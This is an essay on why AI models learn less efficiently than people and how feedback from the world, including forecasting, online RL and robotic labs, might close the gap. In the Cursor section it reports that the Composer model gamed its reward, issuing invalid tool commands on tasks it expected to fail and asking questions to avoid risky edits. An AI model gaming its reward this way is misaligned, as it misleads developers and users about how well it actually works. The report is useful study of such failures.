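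Patel defends combining pretraining with trial and error, but in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) he also makes many of the sceptics' arguments. He assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot remotely within hours, but AI systems trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work with one. Patel isn't sure models have become much better at learning from each example in recent years. He thinks they have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better examples.

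*AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, goes further and argues that a system that is bad at learning probably isn't generally intelligent. It calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would have heard 105 million words by age four. It calls this estimate ludicrously high, and the true number is probably 10 to 100 times lower.

Most of the figures below come from *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a LessWrong post that argues against the sceptics, and from the discussion under it. EfficientZero V2 is a program designed to learn Atari games from very little play.

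| Learner | Experience | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child aged 12 | About 100 million words | *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* |
| Large open language models | 15–40 trillion tokens | *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* |
| AlphaZero | About 40 million games | Steven Byrnes, in the discussion |
| Professional player | About 110,000 games | Assumes ten games a day for 30 years |
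| EfficientZero V2 | About 2 hours of play per game | *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* |
| Teenage driver | About 20 hours of practice | *The data black hole at the center of AI* |

A token is usually a little shorter than a word, so the language models' token counts can be roughly compared with the child's word count. The models use between 150,000 and 400,000 times as much text as the child. AlphaZero and the professional can be compared by number of games, but AlphaZero ends up far stronger. Games can't be converted into words or hours of driving, and Atari games are much simpler than Go.

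EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of 26 games, but its results were very uneven. It scored 112,000 on Crazy Climber, where the human score was 36,000, and 100 on Private Eye, where rewards are rare and the human score was about 70,000. Like MuZero, it learns a model of the game and uses it to search. It learns more from its limited play by going back over old games as it improves.

Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, objects to leaving this extra practice out of a comparison with people. He would still care about AlphaZero's 40 million games even if it had needed only 100 real ones to learn the rules and had played the rest "in its head". The objection is fair if the question is how efficiently a brain learns. But real attempts are the main expense for a system that has to learn from patients or laboratory experiments, and EfficientZero shows that computation can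 replace many of them.

### Byrnes's missing algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that the brain uses a more powerful learning algorithm than any AI researchers have found. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million units with a similar structure, and he thinks it is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, which our ancestors didn't need on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple algorithm can learn almost anything, and that language models don't have it.

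In his view, language models get their abilities almost entirely by imitating human text. Children don't depend on imitation in the same way, since those who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model that had never seen grammatical text wouldn't invent a grammar.

Byrnes compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero because both would have to learn from scratch. The comparison is about where knowledge comes from, and it doesn't explain why people learn so quickly. AlphaZero learned very little from each example.

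Byrnes also makes a more careful version of the driving argument. He accepts that comparing a teenager's hours of practice with everything Waymo has collected is unfair, because the teenager has years of other experience. He then imagines a general learning algorithm that spends the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, before getting 30 hours of practice in a car. If any known algorithm could learn to drive this way, he argues, somebody would have done it already, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

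*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes much of the difference to the size of the computer in the car. Tesla's has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters, while the brain has around 150 trillion synapses (connections between neurons). The post gives a 60 percent chance that a vastly larger version of EfficientZero V2 could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving. Even at eight hours a day, that is nearly 6,000 hours, so there would still be a difference for Byrnes to explain.

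The brain is good evidence that a system can learn from far less data than today's models use. It is weaker evidence for Byrnes's guess that human-level AI could be trained from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, because an algorithm can need very little data and still need an enormous amount of computation. Much of Byrnes's forecast of a sudden takeoff depends on that guess.

Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and he pointed to coding and mathematics as evidence. Evolution might explain why people are good at seeing and walking, but it didn't prepare them for programming. People still learn programming from less data and more robustly than models do, which Sutskever took to mean that people have "better machine learning, period", as CTech reported. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for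 10,000 hours and excels at it without becoming good at much else. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what models can do. Better results in mathematics and programming don't refute his claim about generalisation if models needed far more practice than people to achieve them.

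### How many bits a token or a reward contains

One way to compare training signals is to count the bits of information in them. If a model gave the correct next token a probability of $p$, that token provides $-\log_2 p$ bits. In the ammonia example, the model gave "normal" a probability of 20 percent, so the word provided about 2.3 bits.

For a pass-or-fail reward, the average information per attempt depends on the probability $p$ that the model succeeds:

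$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An attempt that is marked only as a success or a failure gives at most one bit of information on average. If the model's probability of success, $p$, is 0.01, a success gives 6.6 bits but happens only about once in 100 attempts. Each failure gives about 0.014 bits because the model was expected to fail. The average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

| Chance of a correct answer | Bits from seeing the correct answer | Average bits from pass or fail |
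| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 50,000 | 15.6 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The less a model knows, the more it can learn from being shown the answer and the less it can learn from guessing. This helps explain why reinforcement learning needs a pretrained model. It also explains one advantage of self-play. A player facing an equally strong opponent wins about half the time, and each result is most informative at that win rate.

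The gap widens when the answers are long. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that a model gets about 3 bits of information from each token late in pretraining, but less than one bit from every 10,000 tokens it writes during reinforcement learning. Overall, he puts the difference at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times.

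Ord checks the 3-bit estimate against GPT-4. He assumes that the model has about $10^{12}$ parameters, which can store roughly $3\times10^{13}$ bits, and that it was trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens. That gives it room to store about 3 bits per token, but doesn't show that it learned that much. Some of the surprise in text is random, and a model can't learn anything from that part.

John Schulman and colleagues tested a consequence of this argument in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). If reinforcement learning provides so little information, a model shouldn't need to change many parameters to absorb it. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves each of the model's original tables of parameters $W$ alone and trains a small addition to it:

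$$W' = W+\gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. At the smallest setting, $B$ is a single column of numbers and $A$ is a single row. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, $B$ and $A$ together have only 8,192 adjustable numbers, while the table has almost 17 million entries.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits. The smallest version of LoRA trained about 3 million parameters and did as well as training all 8 billion. When the models learned from written examples instead, small additions fell behind once the dataset was too large for them. These results fit the argument, but they don't measure how much the model learned. A small addition might also be enough if the model only had to make a simple change to its behaviour.

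Thinking Machines applied the same count to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose 5.3 million attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits. DeepSeek had pretrained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which at 3 bits each would contain about 44 trillion bits, or 8 million times as many. Yet the reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME score about fivefold, so the number of bits is a poor measure of how much a stage of training improves a model.

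AlphaZero gets much more information from a game than the result alone, because the search gives the network a full set of improved move probabilities at every turn. In the earlier example with three legal moves, the search's probabilities differ from the network's by about 0.37 bits. If every position in a 200-move game provided that much, the search would supply about 75 bits and the result about one.

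A program can also get a target at every move without search. QZero, Liu and Wang's Go program, first learned from the results of whole games. It then learned to make its estimate for each position match its estimate for the next one, so information about the result gradually spread back to earlier positions. It also stored old games and learned from them again.

### Are all bits worth the same?

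Defenders of reinforcement learning reply that the few bits in a reward are relevant to the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which is basically impossible in pretraining. According to the essay, this is because pretraining corrects a model on every token, including many that have nothing to do with the task, while a reward corrects it only on whether it succeeded. In a worked solution to a mathematics problem, most tokens reflect how the writer likes to phrase things, and the corrections for those tokens can outweigh the few that matter.

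The essay also notes that reinforcement learning works better than fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers, even though fine-tuning gives a correction on every token. This is less convincing than it looks, because the model wrote those tokens itself and the only new information is that the verifier accepted the answer. Both methods get that information from the same pass-or-fail result, and this kind of fine-tuning discards the failures.

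*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, which describes itself as speculative, also argues that rewards contain too little information to teach a model language from scratch, but that they work when the model needs only a small, precise change. For harder tasks, developers therefore add "mid-training", in which the model predicts text resembling the behaviour they want before it starts trial and error.

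Game-playing programs that started from scratch had to learn everything from their rewards. The essay suggests that larger networks helped these programs less than they helped language models because the rewards carried too little information for a larger network to use. The essay counts AlphaZero among these programs, although AlphaZero's search gave it much more to learn from than a reward alone.

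### What people start with

Many studies compare a person who has spent years learning about the world with a network that has random parameters. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues changed the graphics of a simple video game. When they hid the clues that people use to recognise objects, the average time players took to finish rose from less than two minutes to more than 20. In a smaller, related game, removing several of these clues hardly affected a reinforcement learning program, because it had started without the knowledge that people climb ladders or that keys open doors.

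The experiment shows that prior knowledge matters a great deal, but it doesn't show whether that knowledge comes from evolution or from childhood. Patel doubts that evolution could have supplied the equivalent of pretraining, because the genome is too small. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, while *AI Learning Efficiency* gives about 700 megabytes. The figures differ mostly because the genome's roughly 3 billion letters take up 3 gigabytes at one byte each, but two bits are enough to store each one, since there are only four possible letters. Even a small language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 12 gigabytes, and the genome also has to describe the rest of the body.

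The genome therefore can't contain anything like a trained network, but it could contain a very good method for training one. Patel thinks evolution found the right settings and goals for learning, such as curiosity, and that people learn the equivalent of a network's parameters during their lives. This weakens the claim that evolution did our pretraining and makes Byrnes's claim about a better algorithm more plausible.

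Children also get far more data than the words they hear. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as the text used to train a large open model contains. Byrnes and Patel both reply that people born blind are just as intelligent as everyone else. That is strong evidence that the amount of visual data isn't what makes people learn quickly, although blind children still touch things, move around and use their other senses to learn what their actions do.

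The brain's size might help too, since larger models need less text to reach the same loss. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind described this with a formula from their Chinchilla project:

$$L = E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, $E$ is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. With $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$, the parameter term is 0.82 times the data term when developers divide their computing optimally between model size and data. An infinitely large network would remove the parameter term. The data term could then be 1.82 times as large for the same loss, so the model would need only $1/1.82^{1/0.28}$, or about an eighth, of the data.

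Patel rounds this to a tenth and concludes that size can't explain a difference of thousands or millions of times. That is right for models that learn the way current ones do, but the formula doesn't cover other learning algorithms, and nobody has tested it on an infinite network.

Trained models can also learn quickly within a conversation. A model can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading its documentation once, or pick up a new notation from a single example. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* compares this to a child who already knows about animals and learns the word "zebra" from one picture. It shows that networks don't always need a lot of data, and that much of their apparent inefficiency comes from starting with no knowledge.

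But Patel points out that developers still need a lot of data to add a skill to a model already trained on most of the internet. They hire hundreds of experts to write examples and grading instructions for each skill, and the model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. An educated person can learn a new programming language without hundreds of experts to teach it. Such a person is a better comparison for the model than a baby, because both the person and the model start with a great deal of knowledge.

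### Getting more from a limited supply of text

Developers had little reason to use text efficiently while they could easily collect more of it. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated the supply of usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, and predicted that developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. The largest open training sets now contain about 40 trillion tokens.

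The simplest way to get more from a limited supply of text is to train on it more than once. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as having four times as much new text. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, gets more from the same text than repetition does. It finds pairs of documents on similar subjects and trains a model to write one from the other. That model then writes new documents to add to the training text. In models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, this produced up to about 60 percent of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much original text. The new documents add no new observations of the world, but they help the model learn what existing documents have in common.

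Before training a model on text, Lee and colleagues (2026) had it predict cellular automata, which contained no information about the world. Each automaton had a different hidden rule, and they kept only patterns that were neither too simple nor too chaotic. After about 160 million tokens of this, the model learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch. It even did better than a model that had started with 1.6 billion tokens of web text. The model seems to have learned from the automata how to work out a rule from examples and keep applying it. This gives some support to Silver's hope that skills learned in a simulated world will transfer to the real one, although learning to predict text faster is a modest kind of transfer.

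Researchers in the BabyLM Challenge train language models on much less text, at most 100 million words, which is about as many as the organisers think a 13-year-old has encountered. Some entrants arranged the text from easy to difficult, as a parent or teacher might, but this brought little improvement, so children's advantage probably doesn't come mainly from hearing things in a helpful order.

Cutting the text a model needs by a factor of four, or even 20, would matter a great deal to a company that was running out of text. But these reductions are very small next to the difference of 150,000 times or more between models and children. Some of the methods also use extra computing, so they don't provide the low-compute learning that Byrnes expects.

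### When slow learning is affordable

Machines can be useful even if they learn much less efficiently than people. Patel imagines someone who had to read every public repository on the code-sharing website GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train that person, because they would be old before they finished and could then work on only one project at a time. A model can do the reading quickly, and its developer can spread the cost over billions of uses. Playing 40 million games was similarly practical for AlphaZero because thousands of chips could play at the same time.

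This works best for common tasks. A company can pay lawyers to write thousands of sample contracts, but it can't produce thousands of outbreaks of a new disease. For a rare illness or an experiment that takes a year, the number of examples may be fixed, and a system that needs more can't learn the task that way. Patel thinks many jobs, including software engineering, involve some problems of this kind, and he would bet that employers will want more human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026.

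## Feedback from the world after pretraining

When existing records of a rare disease contain too few cases, more information has to come from new patients. A language model would then need live feedback to learn from the results of its own actions.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that most abilities depend on feedback from the world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed expects AI systems that improve themselves inside a data centre to get better at tests without getting much better at the work those tests are meant to measure.

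### Training on chess commentary

Reed thinks models become good at what they practise, and that for most work they have nothing to practise on. The text they learn from describes a task, comments on it or gives advice, but doesn't record the steps of doing it. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. His example is Dominion, a board game with plenty of strategy advice online. Claude, Anthropic's language model, writes persuasively about Dominion but isn't great at playing it. He thinks this is because its training rewarded advice that looks good rather than strategies that win.

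Reed exempts code because a program is itself text, so a model that correctly predicts a program file has written the program. It could correctly predict a politician's biography without having won an election. Code also has checkable rewards. Reed asks how good coding models would be if the internet had never existed, and guesses that people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours making up for the missing data. He believes most other tasks are now where coding would be without the internet. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help, because even a very efficient learner can't learn a skill from no examples.

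The comparison with commentary goes too far. The chess models trained on Lichess games learned to play at amateur level from game records alone, and a lot of real text resembles a game record more than a commentary. A hospital report lists the treatments and whether the patient recovered. A court transcript contains the lawyers' questions and the witnesses' answers. Reed's point is much stronger for work that leaves few public records, such as private negotiations or a company's daily decisions.

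Reed gives two reasons why simulation can't replace feedback from the world. The first is that nobody can measure whether a system is improving without access to the real task. Even in coding, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the SWE-bench benchmark. The second, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that some information about a market doesn't exist until people reveal what they want by choosing. For example, a simulator has no data on how customers will respond to a product that nobody has offered them. Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any simulator, leads to a similar conclusion.

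### Ways around the missing data

AI companies are betting that models won't need to practise every job, as Patel describes in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. If a model trains on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of settings, it may learn general skills, such as recovering from mistakes and making progress on a vague task for weeks. It could then learn a new job from the information it receives while working, without any change to its parameters. New employees often take six months to become useful, and a large enough context window might hold six months of work experience.

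Patel doubts that this will be enough, because progress has been slow even on some tasks that are easy to check. A program can check whether a model has ordered the right item from a website, yet models have improved much less at using computers than at coding. He thinks a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that a model can attempt it thousands of times from the same starting point. Developers can make a thousand copies of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand bots trying the same checkout page. Patel expects AI to get good enough at coding to build accurate copies of websites, which would solve the problem for websites but wouldn't help a model learn to win elections or court cases.

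A reader of Reed's essay objected that generalisation can improve suddenly after enough training, and that companies could start by collecting feedback in industries where deployment is easy. Nobody knows how much training such an improvement would take, or whether it would happen for the tasks Reed has in mind.

Developers can also build simulators from real results. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to propose AI experiments. Testing a proposal normally means training another model, so a "research world model" instead predicts the result from records of earlier experiments. Grading a proposal then takes a single call to a language model, which requires much less compute. But the predictions are likely to be least reliable for proposals unlike anything in the records, which are the ones that could lead to a discovery.

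### Forecasts that time can grade

Forecasting gives a model real outcomes to learn from without waiting for anyone to grade its work. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and showed the model news headlines from before that date. The model gave a probability $p$ that the event would happen, and its reward was

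$$R=-(p-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose the model makes two attempts at a question and gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2. If the event doesn't happen, the rewards are the negative squared errors, −0.49 and −0.04. Their average is −0.265, so the forecast of 0.2 scores 0.225 above average and the forecast of 0.7 scores 0.225 below. Training makes the reasoning behind 0.2 more likely and the reasoning behind 0.7 less likely. Someone had to record what happened, but no human wrote the better forecast or judged the reasoning.

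One outcome can still mislead the model. If the true chance of the event is $q$, the average squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The last term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The first is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance, so over many questions the model does best by reporting honest probabilities. For an event with a 30 percent chance:

| Forecast | Error if it doesn't happen | Error if it happens | Average error |
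| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |

Three times in ten, the event happens and training rewards the forecast of 0.7 over the much better forecast of 0.2.

Turtel and colleagues found that DeepSeek's training method made models overconfident on this task. Suppose an event has a 5 percent chance of happening and the model makes two forecasts, 0.05 and 0. The forecast of 0 has a slightly smaller error 19 times out of 20 and a much larger error the other time. Over many events, 0.05 has the lower average error. But DeepSeek's method divides by the group's standard deviation, so the better forecast gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, however large the gap between them. Training therefore favours 0, which is better more often. With this method, 39 percent of the model's forecasts were below 10 percent or above 90 percent.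 Without the division, the share fell to 8 percent, but some answers turned into a mixture of English, Chinese and gibberish. The researchers then added penalties for gibberish and for missing explanations.

The best model used 100,000 additional, automatically generated questions and combined seven forecasts for each test question. The 1,265 test questions all came from after the training period. Answering 50 percent every time would give an average squared error of 0.25.

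| Forecaster | Average squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Original 14-billion-parameter model | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 |

The trained model beat o1, a leading model at the time that was probably 10 to 100 times larger, but the market was still clearly better than both.

An earlier experiment gives better evidence that the outcomes caused this kind of improvement. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes fine-tuning two models on pairs of their own forecasts, ranked by how close each was to the actual outcome. The fine-tuned models were 7 to 10 percent more accurate than the original models and than copies fine-tuned in the same way with randomly assigned outcomes. The copies had seen the same questions and information, so exposure to that material can't explain the difference.

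Later projects used larger models and gave them more to do. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, reduced the error of a 32-billion-parameter model by 27 percent, after which it beat a model seven times its size. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let a model search the web for evidence during training, so the reward also affected how it searched. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions, practically tying with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256, at about 5 percent of the cost. If the scale is the same as in Turtel's first experiment, both did slightly worse than if they had answered 50 percent every time, although the questions may have been unusually hard. *FutureWorld* (2026) replaces old questions with a live stream of new ones, which also ensures that a model hasn't already read the answers.

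These experiments show that a language model can keep learning from events after pretraining. But the model's forecasts don't affect the events, so it learns only what happened, not what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Sutton's complaint that language models don't learn from the consequences of their own actions therefore still applies. For example, a business needs to know how many more customers it would have had at a lower price, but the outcome of a forecasting question about its sales only shows what it sold at the price it charged.

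### Updating a model from its users

The coding company Cursor trains models on how people respond to them. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

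$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

Cursor's model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25 percent. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since $0.79\times1.28$ is about 1.01, users would have accepted about as many suggestions as before while rejecting far fewer. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from learning when not to make a suggestion.

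Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can release an improved version every five hours, after checking it on a set of tests. In a comparison between versions, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains are modest and were reported by the company that sells the product, but they show that developers can update a widely used model from live feedback several times a day.

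Composer also found ways to game its reward. Cursor originally discarded attempts with invalid tool commands, so Composer learned to give invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it avoided risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, since they want working code and complain when they don't get it. This is an advantage over a fixed test, but only for faults that users notice, and someone can accept code with a security hole and keep it for years.

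Reed exempts coding from his argument, but Cursor's reason for using live feedback to train its coding model supports him. Jackson and colleagues say that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. If a simulated user isn't good enough for training a coding model, a simulated voter or customer is unlikely to be good enough for training a model to do work that depends mostly on people.

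### Sending proposals to a laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find a cheaper way of making proteins without living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments over six months in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 chose the mixtures of ingredients, robots tested them, and the model used the results to design the next round. The best of the 29,527 different mixtures produced a test protein for $422 per gram and yielded 27 percent more protein than the best published method, which cost $698 per gram.

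It is hard to say how much of this came from the laboratory's feedback. Performance jumped after staff improved two of the main ingredients before the fourth round and gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Staff also had to make the measurements more reliable. At first, results for identical mixtures often had a standard deviation of more than 40 percent of their average, which GPT-5 pointed out in its notes. Staff changed some of the chemical solutions, which brought the typical figure down to 17 percent. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) adds that the result covers only one protein and one production system.

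GPT-5 received the results as data files, and the paper doesn't describe any change to the model's parameters. GPT-5 could use the results to plan the next round, but a new copy would start without this information unless OpenAI later trained the model on it.

Computers can also produce proposals much faster than laboratories can test them. *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Claude generated 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours for an Anthropic project. The laboratory tested 211 of them, or about one in 1,500, and 17 bound to their targets as strongly as required. The rest were filtered out without a laboratory test, so nobody learned whether any of them were better.

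Experiments are expensive, but a model can practise choosing them by using ones that people have already done. *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,389 CRISPR screens, in which biologists alter many genes to find out which ones affect a particular trait. The model picks 100 genes, sees which ones had an effect, and picks another 100, for ten rounds. It sees results only for the genes it picks, as it would in a new experiment, but it doesn't have to wait for lab work.

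The best system used a general language model for the first three rounds, then a smaller network trained on past screens. It found 27.7 percent of the important genes after testing about 5 percent of the candidates, or 5.67 times as many as random choice would have found. In one screen, the smaller network's fourth batch contained 11 important genes when it could see the earlier results, but only 7 when it couldn't. It had learned to use feedback, partly because training rewarded it for discoveries beyond those it would have made without feedback. The skill also carried over to types of screen left out of training, which gives some support to the companies' bet on transfer.

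General-purpose models don't reliably use feedback this way, and Edwards and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether they do. Leash Biosciences, an American startup, has built similar training environments from 44 billion measurements of how molecules interact with proteins. *ИИ-учёных будут обучать на 44 млрд результатов реальных экспериментов* (2026) reports that AI agents ran about 100,000 sequences of experiments in these environments within six weeks. The agents sometimes chose unpromising experiments and didn't always change their strategy when results contradicted their predictions.

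Records of past experiments also have gaps. Periodic Labs, a startup that wants to discover new superconductors, says in its launch statement that it is building its own automated laboratories partly because scientists seldom publish negative results (Marginal Revolution, *AI Scientists in the Lab*, 2025). A model trained only on published successes would have little chance to learn which plausible ideas fail.

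### Slow results and long tasks

Cursor gets most of its feedback within an hour, from millions of similar interactions. Most work doesn't provide feedback that quickly or from so many similar cases. A program can check a mathematical proof at almost no cost, but in medicine, as Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

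Delay also causes a problem for reinforcement learning. The method Cursor uses for Tab assumes that the current version of the model made the choices it is learning from. If a result takes a year to arrive, the developer has probably replaced the model that made the decision. The new model might never make that decision, so the result is less useful for improving it.

Long tasks also make it harder to tell which action caused the result. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, gives the example of a robot that can't fit part of an espresso machine into place because it earlier picked the part up at a bad angle. Developers can find the cause by having the robot repeat the task with different grips. DeepSeek's method likewise compares 16 answers to the same question. Such comparisons aren't possible for a task like founding a company, which can't be repeated under identical conditions.

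A model can learn more from each failure by thinking about what went wrong. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model attempts a task, receives feedback, writes down what it should do differently and tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, training teaches the model to act that way without the written advice. This improved results by up to 81 percent in complex simulated tasks, but only by up to 11 percent in reasoning tasks that used tools. The method depends on the model correctly explaining why it failed. Founders often disagree about why their company failed, and a model would have the same evidence they do.

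### Learning without forgetting

Even if a model gets useful feedback from its work, it needs continual learning to keep what it has learned. Continual learning is the ability to learn during use without losing earlier knowledge. Developers usually freeze a model's parameters before they release it. In January 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* described the lack of continual learning as one of the biggest obstacles to general-purpose AI.

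The main technical problem is catastrophic forgetting. For example, suppose a network has one parameter, $\theta$, and its loss is $(\theta-1)^2$ on an old task and $(\theta-3)^2$ on a new one. After learning the old task, $\theta$ is 1. Training only on the new task moves it to 3, and the loss on the old task rises from 0 to 4, because nothing in the new examples penalises the change. Training on both equally would give $\theta=2$ and a loss of 1 on each. A real network has billions of parameters and can often find values that suit both tasks, but only if something in its training preserves performance on the old one.

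The simplest protection against forgetting is to mix in some of the old data. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on large amounts of new text. They replayed a small share of the original text and temporarily increased the size of the training steps, and the models lost almost no performance on the old kind of text. Reinforcement learning also tends to cause less forgetting than fine-tuning on other people's text, because it trains a model on its own answers and so keeps it closer to its earlier behaviour.

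Some apparent forgetting is reversible. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on a series of classification tasks, then froze everything except the last layer, which turns internal features into an answer. For methods that replayed old examples or copied the earlier model's behaviour, retraining that layer recovered 96 to 99 percent of the lost performance (measured against a model trained on all the tasks together). For plain training on one task after another, it recovered about three quarters. So most of the information was still in the network, but the model couldn't use it until the last layer was retrained. Models whose internal features changed less on old tasks also tended to gain less on new ones. Classifying short texts is much simpler than learning a job, so this trade-off may be worse for harder skills.

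Many developers leave a model's parameters unchanged and instead give it a searchable memory or a library of skills it has written for itself. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a laboratory robot that turns the results of pouring liquids and adjusting acidity into reusable guidance, while its language model stays the same. Patel objects in the essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that a model can't keep adding everything it learns from millions of users to a growing store. People compress their experience into general lessons, and he thinks models will have to do the same in their parameters.

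IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes Google's Nested Learning, which divides a network into parts that update at different speeds, so that some can respond to recent events while others stay nearly fixed. Nested Learning did better than standard designs on several language tests, but the IBM researcher interviewed in the article said it hasn't solved forgetting.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan et al., November 2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that edited its own parameters without the usual training. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model examined its graded answers to mathematics problems and found an internal pattern that distinguished finished answers from those that had run out of space. It weakened that pattern and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 new problems. This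 self-repair is impressive, but the model seems to have corrected an existing fault, which is easier than learning from months of experience in a new job.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Cursor's frequent updates are the closest working example here, but they combine feedback from many users to improve one narrow product, rather than giving each user a model that learns their work as a new employee would. Such a model would also be harder to test, because a company whose model learned separately from a million customers would have a million versions to check, while Cursor can check each new version before releasing it to everyone.

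## What each view predicts about the path to general capability

The views in this debate lead to different forecasts about which tasks AI will master first, how quickly it will improve, and what developers will need more of.

| Main source of ability | Progress depends on | Expected path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting text | Text and computing power | Broad ability early, then steady improvement almost everywhere |
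| Self-play in a simulator | Computing power | Little practical use at first, then a quick rise past the human level |
| Pretraining plus automatic checks | Computing power and reliable verifiers | Fast gains in mathematics and coding, slower gains elsewhere |
| Pretraining plus live feedback | Use in the real economy | Uneven gains, one field at a time |

### More text and more computing

Text covers almost every subject. If learning to predict it is enough to reach general intelligence, a model should be able to do a little of almost everything before it does anything very well, and language models did develop this way.

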